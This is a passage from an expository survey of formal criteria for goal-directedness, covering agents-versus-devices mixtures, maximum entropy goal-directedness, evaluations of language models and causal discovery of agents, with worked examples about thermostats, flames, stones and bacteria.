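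Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation will usually favor a degenerate pair over a realistic account of a person's wants and biases. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and reward. Applying the planner to the reward recovers the policy and takes only a few more lines of code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of little more than the policy, so it is already close to this minimum. A realistic account contains more information, so they expect its program to be longer in most cases.

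We can't reliably tell even whether someone wants a thing or its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

This part of the argument is less secure than the proof that any reward can fit. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined satisfactorily. Their result also concerns how to divide a policy between wants and planning, so simplicity might still help us choose between describing a system by its goals and describing it by its mechanism.

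Researchers often avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. They commonly assume that people choose better actions more often, with random errors. This can go wrong when the errors aren't random. Someone who always leaves too late for the train would seem to want to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about people's values or biases that observation alone can't supply. They note that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some of these assumptions.

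### Restricting the goals

A defender of the optimality criterion can accept all these results and conclude only that we shouldn't allow every goal. When people say that a bacterium is after sugar, they don't mean that its goal is to do whatever it does. The criterion might work if we restricted the goals, although Abel and colleagues would count the restriction as part of the reference frame.

Allowing only simple goals would exclude a reward for reproducing a particular record of a million coin tosses, because describing that goal would normally require listing all the tosses. But it would still allow a reward for cooling like a rock, since the equation for how a rock cools fits on one line.

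Requiring goals to be about outcomes in the surroundings, rather than outputs, achieves little if the observer can still invent the surroundings. The requirement would exclude a reward for following the cooling equation. But the observer could imagine a lamp that goes out permanently when the rock departs from its equation, and say that the rock's goal is to keep the lamp lit.

The restriction works better in the system's real surroundings. In the chamber, the air temperature follows the engineer's schedule whatever the rock does, so the rock's policy does exactly as well as every other policy at any goal about the air.

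Requiring uniqueness is too strict for the thermostat, because a slightly different thermostat might keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees just as well. We can instead ask how likely the goal is to be met by chance. Suppose the room described above starts at 20 degrees and a coin toss decides at each step whether the heater is on. The first step takes the room to 19 or 21, and the next has to bring it back to 20, which happens half the time. Over ten steps, this return has to happen five times, so the room stays in range with probability 1/32, whereas the thermostat keeps it in range every time.

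The marble in a bowl is still a problem. Few other rules for the force on the marble would keep it so close to the bottom, so the bowl does well at a goal about outcomes. It also did well in Powers's test before we tried to block its sensing.

We could also fix the goals before observing the system, using the good states in Virgo and colleagues' theorem. For a robot, these might come from the designer's specification, and for an organism, from a hypothesis about how it evolved. Virgo and colleagues also mention that every state in which the system still exists could count as good. But a rock meets that goal with almost any output, and a thermostat's output has little effect on whether the thermostat survives. A flame's updraught helps keep it burning, so under this goal the flame would look more like an agent than the thermostat.

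A test for a single goal fixed in advance will miss agents with other goals. For example, a test for keeping a room between 19 and 21 degrees would miss a thermostat set to 15. Testing for a list of goals would miss fewer agents, but more systems would pass by accident. If coin tosses would achieve each of 100 goals one time in 32, they would achieve about three of the goals on average. A longer trial reduces this risk. Over 40 steps, the coin would have to be right 20 times to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees, and the chance of that is about one in a million.

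## Comparing a goal description with a mechanical one

A thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range and a bowl keeps a marble near the bottom, both far more reliably than chance would. We could distinguish them by asking whether knowing the goal helps us predict the system better than a plain input-output rule does. It doesn't for the marble, because a rule that gives the force at each position predicts the whole movement, while we can't predict from the goal of being at the bottom how fast the marble gets there or whether it overshoots.

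Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device directly by its input-output rule, and an agent by the function it optimises. They wanted to make Dennett's stances precise, and they begin with three examples from him. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a thrown stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The part of AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead is simpler to describe by its goal, winning at Go, than by its rule, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

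### The calculation

The observer first lists the devices that the system might be. Each device d gives the probability of every possible next output, given the history so far. The observer assigns each one a weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. If the system is a device, the probability of its recorded outputs y, given its inputs x, is

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x).

This is an average over all the devices, called a *mixture*. An observer who used only the best-fitting device could fit any record perfectly by making the list long enough. In the mixture, each device counts only in proportion to its weight, so a longer list is not automatically a better explanation.

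The observer then does the same for agents. For each candidate goal u, they work out which outputs would be best at each step, given a model of the surroundings. (The model may be imperfect, and the agent may improve it as it learns.) The agent picks one of the best outputs with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Averaging over every ε from 0 to 1 gives a probability π_u for the record, and averaging over the goals gives

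M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x).

Finally, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

If the goals make the record nine times as probable as the devices do, this comes to 0.9.

The calculation is a behavioural criterion because it uses only inputs and outputs. It also treats trivial goals in a new way. The goal of doing whatever the system does still fits perfectly, but it must be on the list of goals and be given some weight.

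### The grid world

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons. The candidate goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead, which could be nothing, a wall or one of the balloons. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion deterministic devices. The mixture also included devices that choose at random with fixed probabilities.

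The experimenters moved the triangle themselves and calculated the probability of agency for each path:

| Path | Probability of agency |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 1.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then switches to the green one | 1.00 |
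| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

Rounding obscures large differences in the strength of the evidence. The direct path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. For the wandering path to the blue balloon, the ratio is nearly 100,000. The wandering path gives stronger evidence despite its detours because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

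The score for the path that switches balloons comes from a modified agent mixture, which allows the goal to change. This mixture gives odds of about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The original mixture, in which each agent keeps one goal throughout, gives odds of about a trillion to one in favour of a device. The path and the devices are the same in both calculations, so the result depends entirely on whether the observer considered agents whose goals can change.

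The random path passes the coin-toss check, since it doesn't count as an agent. But its score of 0.92 for being a device does not mean that the device mixture explains it well. By our calculation, giving each move a probability of one quarter would make the path about 20 times as probable as the device mixture does. The method treats every system as one of the listed agents or devices, so it gives the higher score to whichever list fits less badly.

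### A falling stone

A stone dropped straight down is a harder case than the thrown one because it doesn't trace a parabola. We can apply the grid-world formulas to it with our own calculations. Suppose an object already moving down continues through ten open cells, and one of the four balloons lies further down the same column.

For the devices, all ten moves happen in the same situation: the last move was down and the cell ahead is empty. The device mixture starts by giving each direction a probability of 1/4. After n downward moves, it gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). Multiplying the ten probabilities together gives

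M_d = 3! × 10!/13! = 1/286, or about 0.0035.

For the goal directly below, down is always the one best move. The agent mixture doesn't know how reliable the agent is, so it starts by giving the best move a probability of 1/2, and after n good moves it gives the next a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). The product is 1/11. This goal has a weight of 1/4, and the other three add almost nothing if they are elsewhere, so

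M_g ≈ 1/44, or about 0.023.

The probability that the falling object is an agent is therefore 0.023/(0.023 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

The further the object falls, the more probable agency becomes. After T cells, the odds in favour of agency are (T + 2)(T + 3)/24, which gives a probability of 0.33 after one cell, 0.56 after three and 0.998 after a hundred. The agent mixture has to estimate only how often the object errs. The device mixture has to estimate separate probabilities for several directions, so it predicts the object's moves less well.

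If all four balloons are above the object and off to one side, two of the four directions are good moves at each step, and down is never one of them. The agent mixture then gives the record a probability of only about 0.00009, and the probability of agency falls to 0.025. If the balloons are directly overhead, the probability of agency falls to 0.0004.

Balloons that are below the object but well off to one side also give 0.025, because down is then one of two good moves, and an agent with no preference between them would be unlikely to choose down ten times in a row. If the four balloons lie in different columns along the floor of a grid 20 columns wide, a stone dropped from a random column has a balloon directly beneath it one time in five, and so looks like an agent that often.

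Changing the lists has as much effect as moving the balloons:

| Change to the calculation with one balloon directly below | Probability of agency |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| 100 candidate goals instead of four, with only one below | About 0.2 |
| Add three more candidate goals in the same place as the one below | 0.94 |
| Give half the device weight to "always carry on in the same direction" | 0.04 |
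| Give that device a hundredth of the weight | 0.63 |

The trillions of possible rules already included the device that always carries on, but with hardly any weight. Anyone who knows how stones fall would give it more weight, and the stone would then no longer look like an agent.

### Agents written as devices

Ray Solomonoff's scheme could avoid the need to choose the lists by including every device that a computer program can describe, but Orseau and colleagues point out that it blurs the distinction between agents and devices. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simple rules get the most weight. If the system follows any computable rule, the weighted mixture of programs soon predicts it almost as well as someone who knows the rule.

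The problem is that one of the programs is a planner, which reads a description of a goal and works out what to do. Let its length be c bits. If we attach it to a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe, we get a device of about ℓ + c bits that behaves exactly like the agent with that goal. Every agent is therefore also on the list of devices, at an extra cost that never exceeds c bits. If the goals have weights of the same kind, it follows that

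M_d ≥ 2^(−c) M_g,

so the odds in favour of agency can never exceed 2^c to one, however long the record.

This limit would hardly matter if c were 100 bits, but if c were 3 bits, the odds could never exceed 8 to 1, and no system could have a probability of agency above 0.89. The value of c depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity does. More data wouldn't raise the limit, because once the device mixture has converged on the planner with the right goal, it predicts each new output as well as the agent mixture does, and the odds stop changing.

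Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's weights with a *speed prior*, which lowers a program's weight according to its running time as well as its length. A device that plans then loses weight for the time its planning takes, while an agent does not, because the observer works out the best outputs for any agent anyway.

The comparison can also favor agents too much. If any device can also be written as an agent, and agents are not penalized for computation, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore propose a handicap for agents, for example a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ) for a goal of ℓ bits. For a 20-bit goal, this reduces the weight by a factor of about a million. If a goal and a device both fit perfectly, the goal then gets more weight only if its length in bits is less than half the device's total penalty for length and time. They offer the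 doubling only as an example, and their argument does not show that it is the right handicap.

The penalty for computing time makes most sense as a fact about the observer, who may find it easier to predict a system from its goal than by running its code, as with Dennett's chess program. Orseau and colleagues let the weights depend on the observer's computing power and background knowledge. Two observers with different computers might then disagree about whether the same thermostat is an agent without either being wrong.

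### Comparing a goal with chance

A simpler approach drops the devices and measures how much better a goal predicts the system's behavior than random choice does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call their version *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), where entropy is a measure of how random a policy is.

Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse sees the cheese and moves one way or the other. To calculate its MEG, an observer proceeds as follows:

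1. Choose a decision (which way the mouse moves), an outcome (whether it gets the cheese) and a utility function for the outcome.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Compare its predictions with those of someone who thinks every option equally likely.

The second step covers agents of every level of skill without assuming anything else about how they behave. For a single decision, the resulting policies choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent picks better options. In symbols,

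MEG = max E[Σ (ln p(D) − ln(1/n))],

where p(D) is the predicted probability of the decision actually made, n is the number of options, the sum covers all the decisions, E is the average over the system's behaviour, and the maximum is over the policies from step 2.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A prediction that gives each direction a probability of one half averages ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 0.69 for one that always goes to the cheese or always runs away from it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give cases like running away a minus sign.

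Changing the units of utility provably does not affect MEG, so it satisfies at least part of the requirement about harmless recoding. MEG is also zero for any outcome that the system can't influence. If we don't know the goal, we can take the highest MEG across a class of utility functions. But we must leave the system's own actions out of the outcomes, because every deterministic policy scores the maximum for some goal about its own actions. We also need to be able to run other policies in the same surroundings, so a passive record is not enough.

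MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff, while gusts of wind sometimes push it towards the edge. As they made the agent's policy more random, its MEG fell almost to zero, as it should. They then enlarged the goal region for an optimal agent. Its MEG for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Reaching a larger goal region is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it, so MEG should fall as the region grows, although it rose slightly between three squares and four.

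When MacDermott and colleagues searched for the best-fitting goal instead of using the true one, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those. With one goal square, the search gave 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward, so it had evidently missed a better-fitting goal. The researchers say the search gives only a lower bound on the score.

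Our four cases reveal a more basic problem. For the thermostat, take the room in which coin tosses had one chance in 32 of keeping the temperature between 19 and 21 degrees for ten steps. That goal dictates five of the ten heater settings and leaves the rest open, so the thermostat's MEG is 5 ln 2, or about 3.5, which is the logarithm of 32. For the bacterium, we can use Lee and McShea's finding that about 52 per cent of its half-second moves went up the gradient. Our results per decision are as follows:

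| System | Options | Goal | MEG per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on a steady day | Warm or cool | Match the air temperature | 0.69 |
| Candle flame after a draught | Straighten or lean further | Be upright | 0.69 |
| Thermostat | Heater on or off | Keep the room at 19 to 21 degrees | 0.35 |
| Swimming bacterium | Move up or down the gradient | Reach more sugar | 0.0008 |

This nearly reverses common sense. A falling stone scores even higher, at 1.39 per step, if we count all four directions as options. The rock scores well because MEG compares it with something that warms and cools at random, which no real rock does. MacDermott and colleagues treat the choice of decision variable as a hypothesis, but MEG does not test whether warming and cooling were ever both possible for the rock.

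A comparison with devices avoids this fault if the list includes the right devices. The rock's equation predicts how much it will warm in the next ten minutes, while the goal of matching the air's temperature predicts only the direction of the change. Similarly, the speeds of the hot gas and the draught predict the angle at which the flame leans. A short rule about tumbling less when the sugar concentration rises probably also predicts the bacterium's behaviour better than a goal does, since a system that only wanted sugar would not turn in random directions. A goal might do better if we recorded the bacterium's responses to dozens of chemicals, because "find food and avoid poisons" could then replace a long list of separate rules.

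*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) falls between the two approaches. It still compares agents with devices, but it roughly approximates the devices by sampling policies uniformly, though it acknowledges that the weighted mixture of Orseau and colleagues seems more elegant. Simple laws of physics would be very rare in a uniform sample, so devices would again be a weak alternative to agents as a description of a rock.

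### Language models

Language models are an obvious place to apply such a measure, because people disagree about whether they pursue goals. MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes, because that text is the model's action. Two later studies gave language models goals outside the text, but used measures other than MEG.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse wanting a goal with being able to achieve it. They define goal-directedness as

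(R − R₀)/(R* − R₀),

where R is how well the system does, R₀ is how well random choices would do, and R* is the best that a system with the same abilities could do. Suppose that our mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time because it has a poor nose and can't tell the right direction more often than that. Its MEG is 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, but its score on this measure is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5), or 1. This helps with the requirement that incompetent agents should still count.

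The models had to stack virtual blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly, though they could measure as often as they liked. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing skills separately, for example by asking a model only to find one block's height. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most performed worse than their separate skills would have allowed. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

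The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. A separate test measured how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. It gave a similar order, except for the three Gemini models among the eight tested.

However, this measure only makes sense for something we already regard as an agent. A falling stone can only fall. If the goal is to get lower, the stone does as well as anything with that limit could, and far better than random movement, so it scores 1. As with the absent-minded driver, comparing a system only with others that share its limits can make anything count as optimal.

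The other study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids drawn in text and compared its moves with the optimal ones. In fully open grids all its moves were optimal, but in the most maze-like ones only 67 per cent were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

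Arghal and colleagues also put a useless key in a grid with no door. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer who tested only the stated goal would record these moves as random errors. A second goal, "collect the key", would predict many of them, so an observer who included it could have found the tendency to move towards keys from behaviour alone. Arghal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that behaviour is not enough and that one must also examine a model's internal states.

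### In the eye of the beholder

All these measures depend on what the observer puts into them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not whether the system has some underlying property.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weaker objections to MEG than they seem. In one, there is no cheese in the grid, so a mouse that wants cheese can't be told apart from one that wanders at random. In another, the mouse is a stone that can't move. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle the stone, but think the result for the black hole depends on how the model is set up. As we read the definition, it doesn't, because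 MEG is zero for every policy when all policies have the same expected utility. Zero is a reasonable score in all three cases because, as MacDermott and colleagues say, it means that these variables provide no evidence of a goal, not that there is no goal.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it might want to keep the cheese from other mice. Each goal can be split into narrower ones without end, so an observer can't test them all.

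We may not need to know which goal a system has to judge whether it has one, because the agent mixture adds up the support for all the goals on the list. When Orseau and colleagues' triangle turned away from the magenta balloon, its path was for a while consistent with more than one of the other balloons as its goal, yet the whole path was still classified as an agent's. Similarly, if "this cheese" and "any cheese" predict the same moves, either one supports the same verdict. How the goals are listed still matters, though, because splitting one goal into several can increase its total weight. Adding three extra copies of the goal below the stone raised the stone's probability of agency from 0.87 to 0.94.

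Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that want the same cheese and choose their moves at the same time. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the causal model contains a loop, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This computational limit matters for systems that reason about each other, but hardly for a thermostat or a flame.

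A defender of these measures can reply that a relative measure can still be used to tell agents from non-agents. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative in their subtitle and describe its result as a subjective probability, so they already concede much of the point. But two observers who agree on the lists and weights must get the same answer, and that answer is very different for a triangle running in circles and one heading for a balloon. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the measures are not fundamentally misguided, and ask mainly that people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

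Agreement alone is not enough, since everyone who used the grid-world lists would agree that the falling stone is probably an agent. The reply is convincing only if we can correct the lists without losing the right verdicts, and in this case we can. Giving half the device weight to "always carry on in the same direction" cuts the stone's probability of agency from 0.87 to 0.04. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon must have turned at least once, because a straight path would have been the shortest. The new device can't have produced that path, so the odds that the triangle is an agent double, from nearly 100,000 to one to nearly 200,000 to one. But we knew to add that device only because we already knew how stones fall. With an unfamiliar system, a high probability of agency may only mean that nobody has thought of the right device.

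## Changing the consequences and watching for adaptation

We can show that the falling stone is not an agent, without knowing how stones fall, by moving the balloon to another column. A system that wants the balloon will change course once it learns of the move, but the stone will keep falling straight down.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition of agency on this kind of experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any agent could, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

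They think their approach has two advantages over the comparison between agents and devices that Orseau and colleagues proposed. That comparison considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. It also struggles with very simple systems. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its rule is already so short that describing it in terms of a goal would hardly be briefer, but the system may still change its choice when the consequences change.

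In system identification, an engineer varies a system's inputs, and in Powers's test, the experimenter disturbs a variable that the system may control. Kenton and colleagues also have the experimenter change *mechanisms*, the rules by which some variables affect others. For example, opening a window disturbs the temperature of a heated room, but rewiring the heater so that it cools the room changes a mechanism, because the thermostat's output now has the opposite effect.

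### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

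pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

An *object-level variable* takes a value in each trial. The three here are the mouse's choice D, its new position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Each object-level variable has a *mechanism variable*, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule for D, the ice setting p for X, and the cheese setting q for U.

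The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can learn of it, so the experimenter repeats the trial many times. To change a mechanism, they alter the ice or the cheese in every trial, wait for the mouse's habits to settle, and record which way it now goes. To change an object-level variable, they might push the mouse left in a single trial.

The best choice depends on both settings:

| Ice setting p | Cheese setting q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
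|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The change has to be large enough to alter which choice is best. If the ice becomes slightly more slippery and p falls to 0.6, choosing right still gives a 58 per cent chance of cheese, so the mouse has no reason to switch. An experimenter who tried only that change would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

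### Recognising a decision and a goal

The first algorithm draws arrows between variables. For each pair, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes one of the pair, and checks whether the other responds. With the ice setting at 0.75, moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left makes the mouse switch from right to left. With the cheese mostly on the right, changing the ice setting from 0.75 to 0.25 also makes the mouse switch. The algorithm therefore draws an arrow from each setting to the decision rule. Training the mouse to go left changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrows run the other way.

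The algorithm then looks for *terminal* arrows, which show what the mouse wants for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else.
2. V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

The arrow from the cheese setting to the decision rule meets both conditions. The first requires no cuts, because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model. For the second, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off. Its choice then doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese, so the mouse has no reason to respond when the cheese moves.

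The arrow from the ice setting fails the first condition. If the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. In both tests, the experimenter has to keep the link cut long enough for the mouse to learn that it is cut.

The second algorithm uses the arrows to classify the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility, or goal, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. In the example, D is a decision, U is a utility, and X is a chance variable because it is neither. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

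Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms find exactly the right decisions and utilities, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must always choose the best available rule and break ties in a fixed order. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. They also assume that terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions. They therefore assume that no flame or other non-agent would pass the test, so the theorem can't show that a flame fails it. They say that without the stronger assumptions, the second algorithm may produce false positives.

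### Trying it on the four cases

Widening the pipe does not change the size of the rock in it, so there is no arrow to the rock's mechanism, and the rock is not an agent.

Kenton and colleagues also say that a thermostat is not an agent by itself. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat follows the same rule and keeps calling for heat as the room gets colder. *The Road to Wanting* describes a similar failure, in which a thermometer is stuck at 67°F and the thermostat runs the heater continuously without learning that this doesn't change the reading.

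By our reasoning, the thermostat also fails the second condition, even though its switch now stays on all day, which might seem like a response. The switch would also stay on all day if we unplugged the heater, because the thermostat responds to the temperature whether or not it can change it.

The following experiment is ours, as Kenton and colleagues don't discuss flames. Suppose we light the middle of a strip of paper whose right half is dry and whose left half is damp. Let D be the direction in which the flame starts to spread, X the half that ends up burning, and U the heat it gives off. The flame first spreads to the right. If we swap the halves, it first spreads to the left. So far, it has followed the dry paper just as the mouse followed the cheese.

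Now, as soon as the flame starts to spread, we put it out and light one of the halves at random, so the flame's initial direction no longer affects which half burns or how much heat it gives off. An ideal mouse would stop following the cheese under these conditions, but each new flame would still start towards the dry half, because dry paper catches fire more easily. The flame responds the same way even when its direction has no effect on the results, so the arrow is not terminal and the flame is not an agent.

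This is a better reason for excluding the flame than saying that it does "only one thing", because we can check it from outside. However, real animals can fail the same test. Suppose a rat presses a lever for food, and we then deliver the food on a timer instead, so that pressing has no effect. The rat will probably press less when the timer delivers plenty of food than when it delivers very little, because it is full. Its pressing still responds to the food supply, so strictly it fails the second condition. The theorem avoids this by assuming ideal agents. An experimenter could avoid it by providing two levers and recording only which one the rat prefers, since being full gives it no reason to favour either.

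The bacterium is a more serious problem. Suppose a device tracked a single cell, lowering the sugar around it whenever it ran and raising the sugar whenever it tumbled. A cell that could learn would start to tumble more. But in the models of bacterial swimming described earlier, the cell's rule is fixed, so it would go on tumbling less whenever the sugar rose. It recovers from a change in the general level of sugar, but it does not learn that its runs have a new effect. By our reasoning, a bacterium on its own fails the test, as the rock and the flame do.

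### Including the process that made the system

Although Kenton and colleagues don't consider the thermostat an agent by itself, they do consider the thermostat and the process that created it an agent together. Its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

Kenton and colleagues say the same about programs that learn by reinforcement. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the policy alone is generally not an agent. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

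This could rescue the bacterium. If runs led away from food for many generations, a population of bacteria would probably evolve a different rule. But the same move also admits things that we wanted to exclude. A plumber who chose a rock to block a pipe would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, and a candle maker would use a thicker wick if a thin one burned badly. Apart from the thermostat, the verdicts here are ours:

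| System | Alone | With the process that made or chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rock that rolled into a pipe | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Rock that a plumber chose to block a pipe | Not an agent | Agent |
| Flame in a wildfire | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Candle flame | Not an agent | Agent |
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Agent |
| Swimming bacterium | Not an agent | Agent |

The criterion doesn't separate the bacterium from the flame if we leave out the creation process. Including that process lets the candle pass along with the bacterium, as would almost anything else that people make on purpose. It would be more natural to call the plumber and the candle maker the agents.

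We could include evolution but leave out human makers. Bacteria would then pass, because their descendants inherit variations in the rule and the more successful variations spread. Wildfires and rocks would still fail, however long we waited. This gives the common-sense ranking, but the agent is now a lineage of bacteria over thousands of generations rather than an individual cell.

Some of the same researchers later treated adaptation as a matter of degree. In an essay in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between systems that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, or by learning from others. For example, people can dress more warmly as soon as they feel cold, while a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. The researchers suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to a change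 by comparing its performance with and without the change. They count bacteria as agents, and rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat.

Observers would disagree less if they stated the timescale. One might say that bacteria adapt within a thousand generations, and another that a single bacterium does not adapt within an hour, and both could be right. But an observer who gives bacteria a thousand generations should give the flame as much time, and apply the same rule about makers to both.

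### Frozen but competent

A frozen policy can still perform its task very well. Suppose we train a program on thousands of grids, each with a visible piece of cheese, and then stop the training. The program will head for the cheese wherever we put it. If we reverse the controls so that "left" moves it right, it will keep heading away from the cheese and never correct itself. By this criterion, the program is therefore not an agent, although we can predict its movements very well from its goal in every ordinary grid.

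This matters because Kenton and colleagues want to find artificial agents that might pursue their goals dangerously, and a frozen policy could do great harm before its inability to adapt hindered it. They reply that including the creation process is often appropriate when we want to detect goal-directed behaviour. We would then learn that training had shaped the policy towards some goal, even though the policy could no longer adapt.

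Language models are harder to classify. A model with frozen weights may read a note saying that the controls are reversed and adjust its moves for the rest of the conversation. Its rule has changed if we define the rule as its response to the grid alone, but not if we count the note as another input. Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained policy "in general" won't be an agent, which allows for such a case. MacDermott and colleagues note that language models can learn some things from a prompt.

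### Choosing the variables

The verdicts also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. In an example from an appendix to *Discovering Agents*, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
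| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues find all three reasonable, because each answers a different question about the same events. They regard the choice of variables as a frame, and Abel and colleagues cite this result in support of their reference frames. According to the abstract of the journal version, reproduced in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

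The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents, since the actor tries to choose the actions the critic rates highly and the critic tries to predict accurately. A simpler model with only the action, its effect and the reward contains one. The method can also merge separate agents by mistake. If a robot helps a person and shares the person's goal, the second algorithm treats them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error and hope to correct it.

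Changing the consequences helps with Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal. To find out whether a mouse wants one particular piece of cheese, an experimenter can replace it and see whether the mouse chases the new piece. This won't separate every possible goal, but one change that the mouse adapts to in the right way is enough to conclude that it is an agent.

### Experiments that nobody can run

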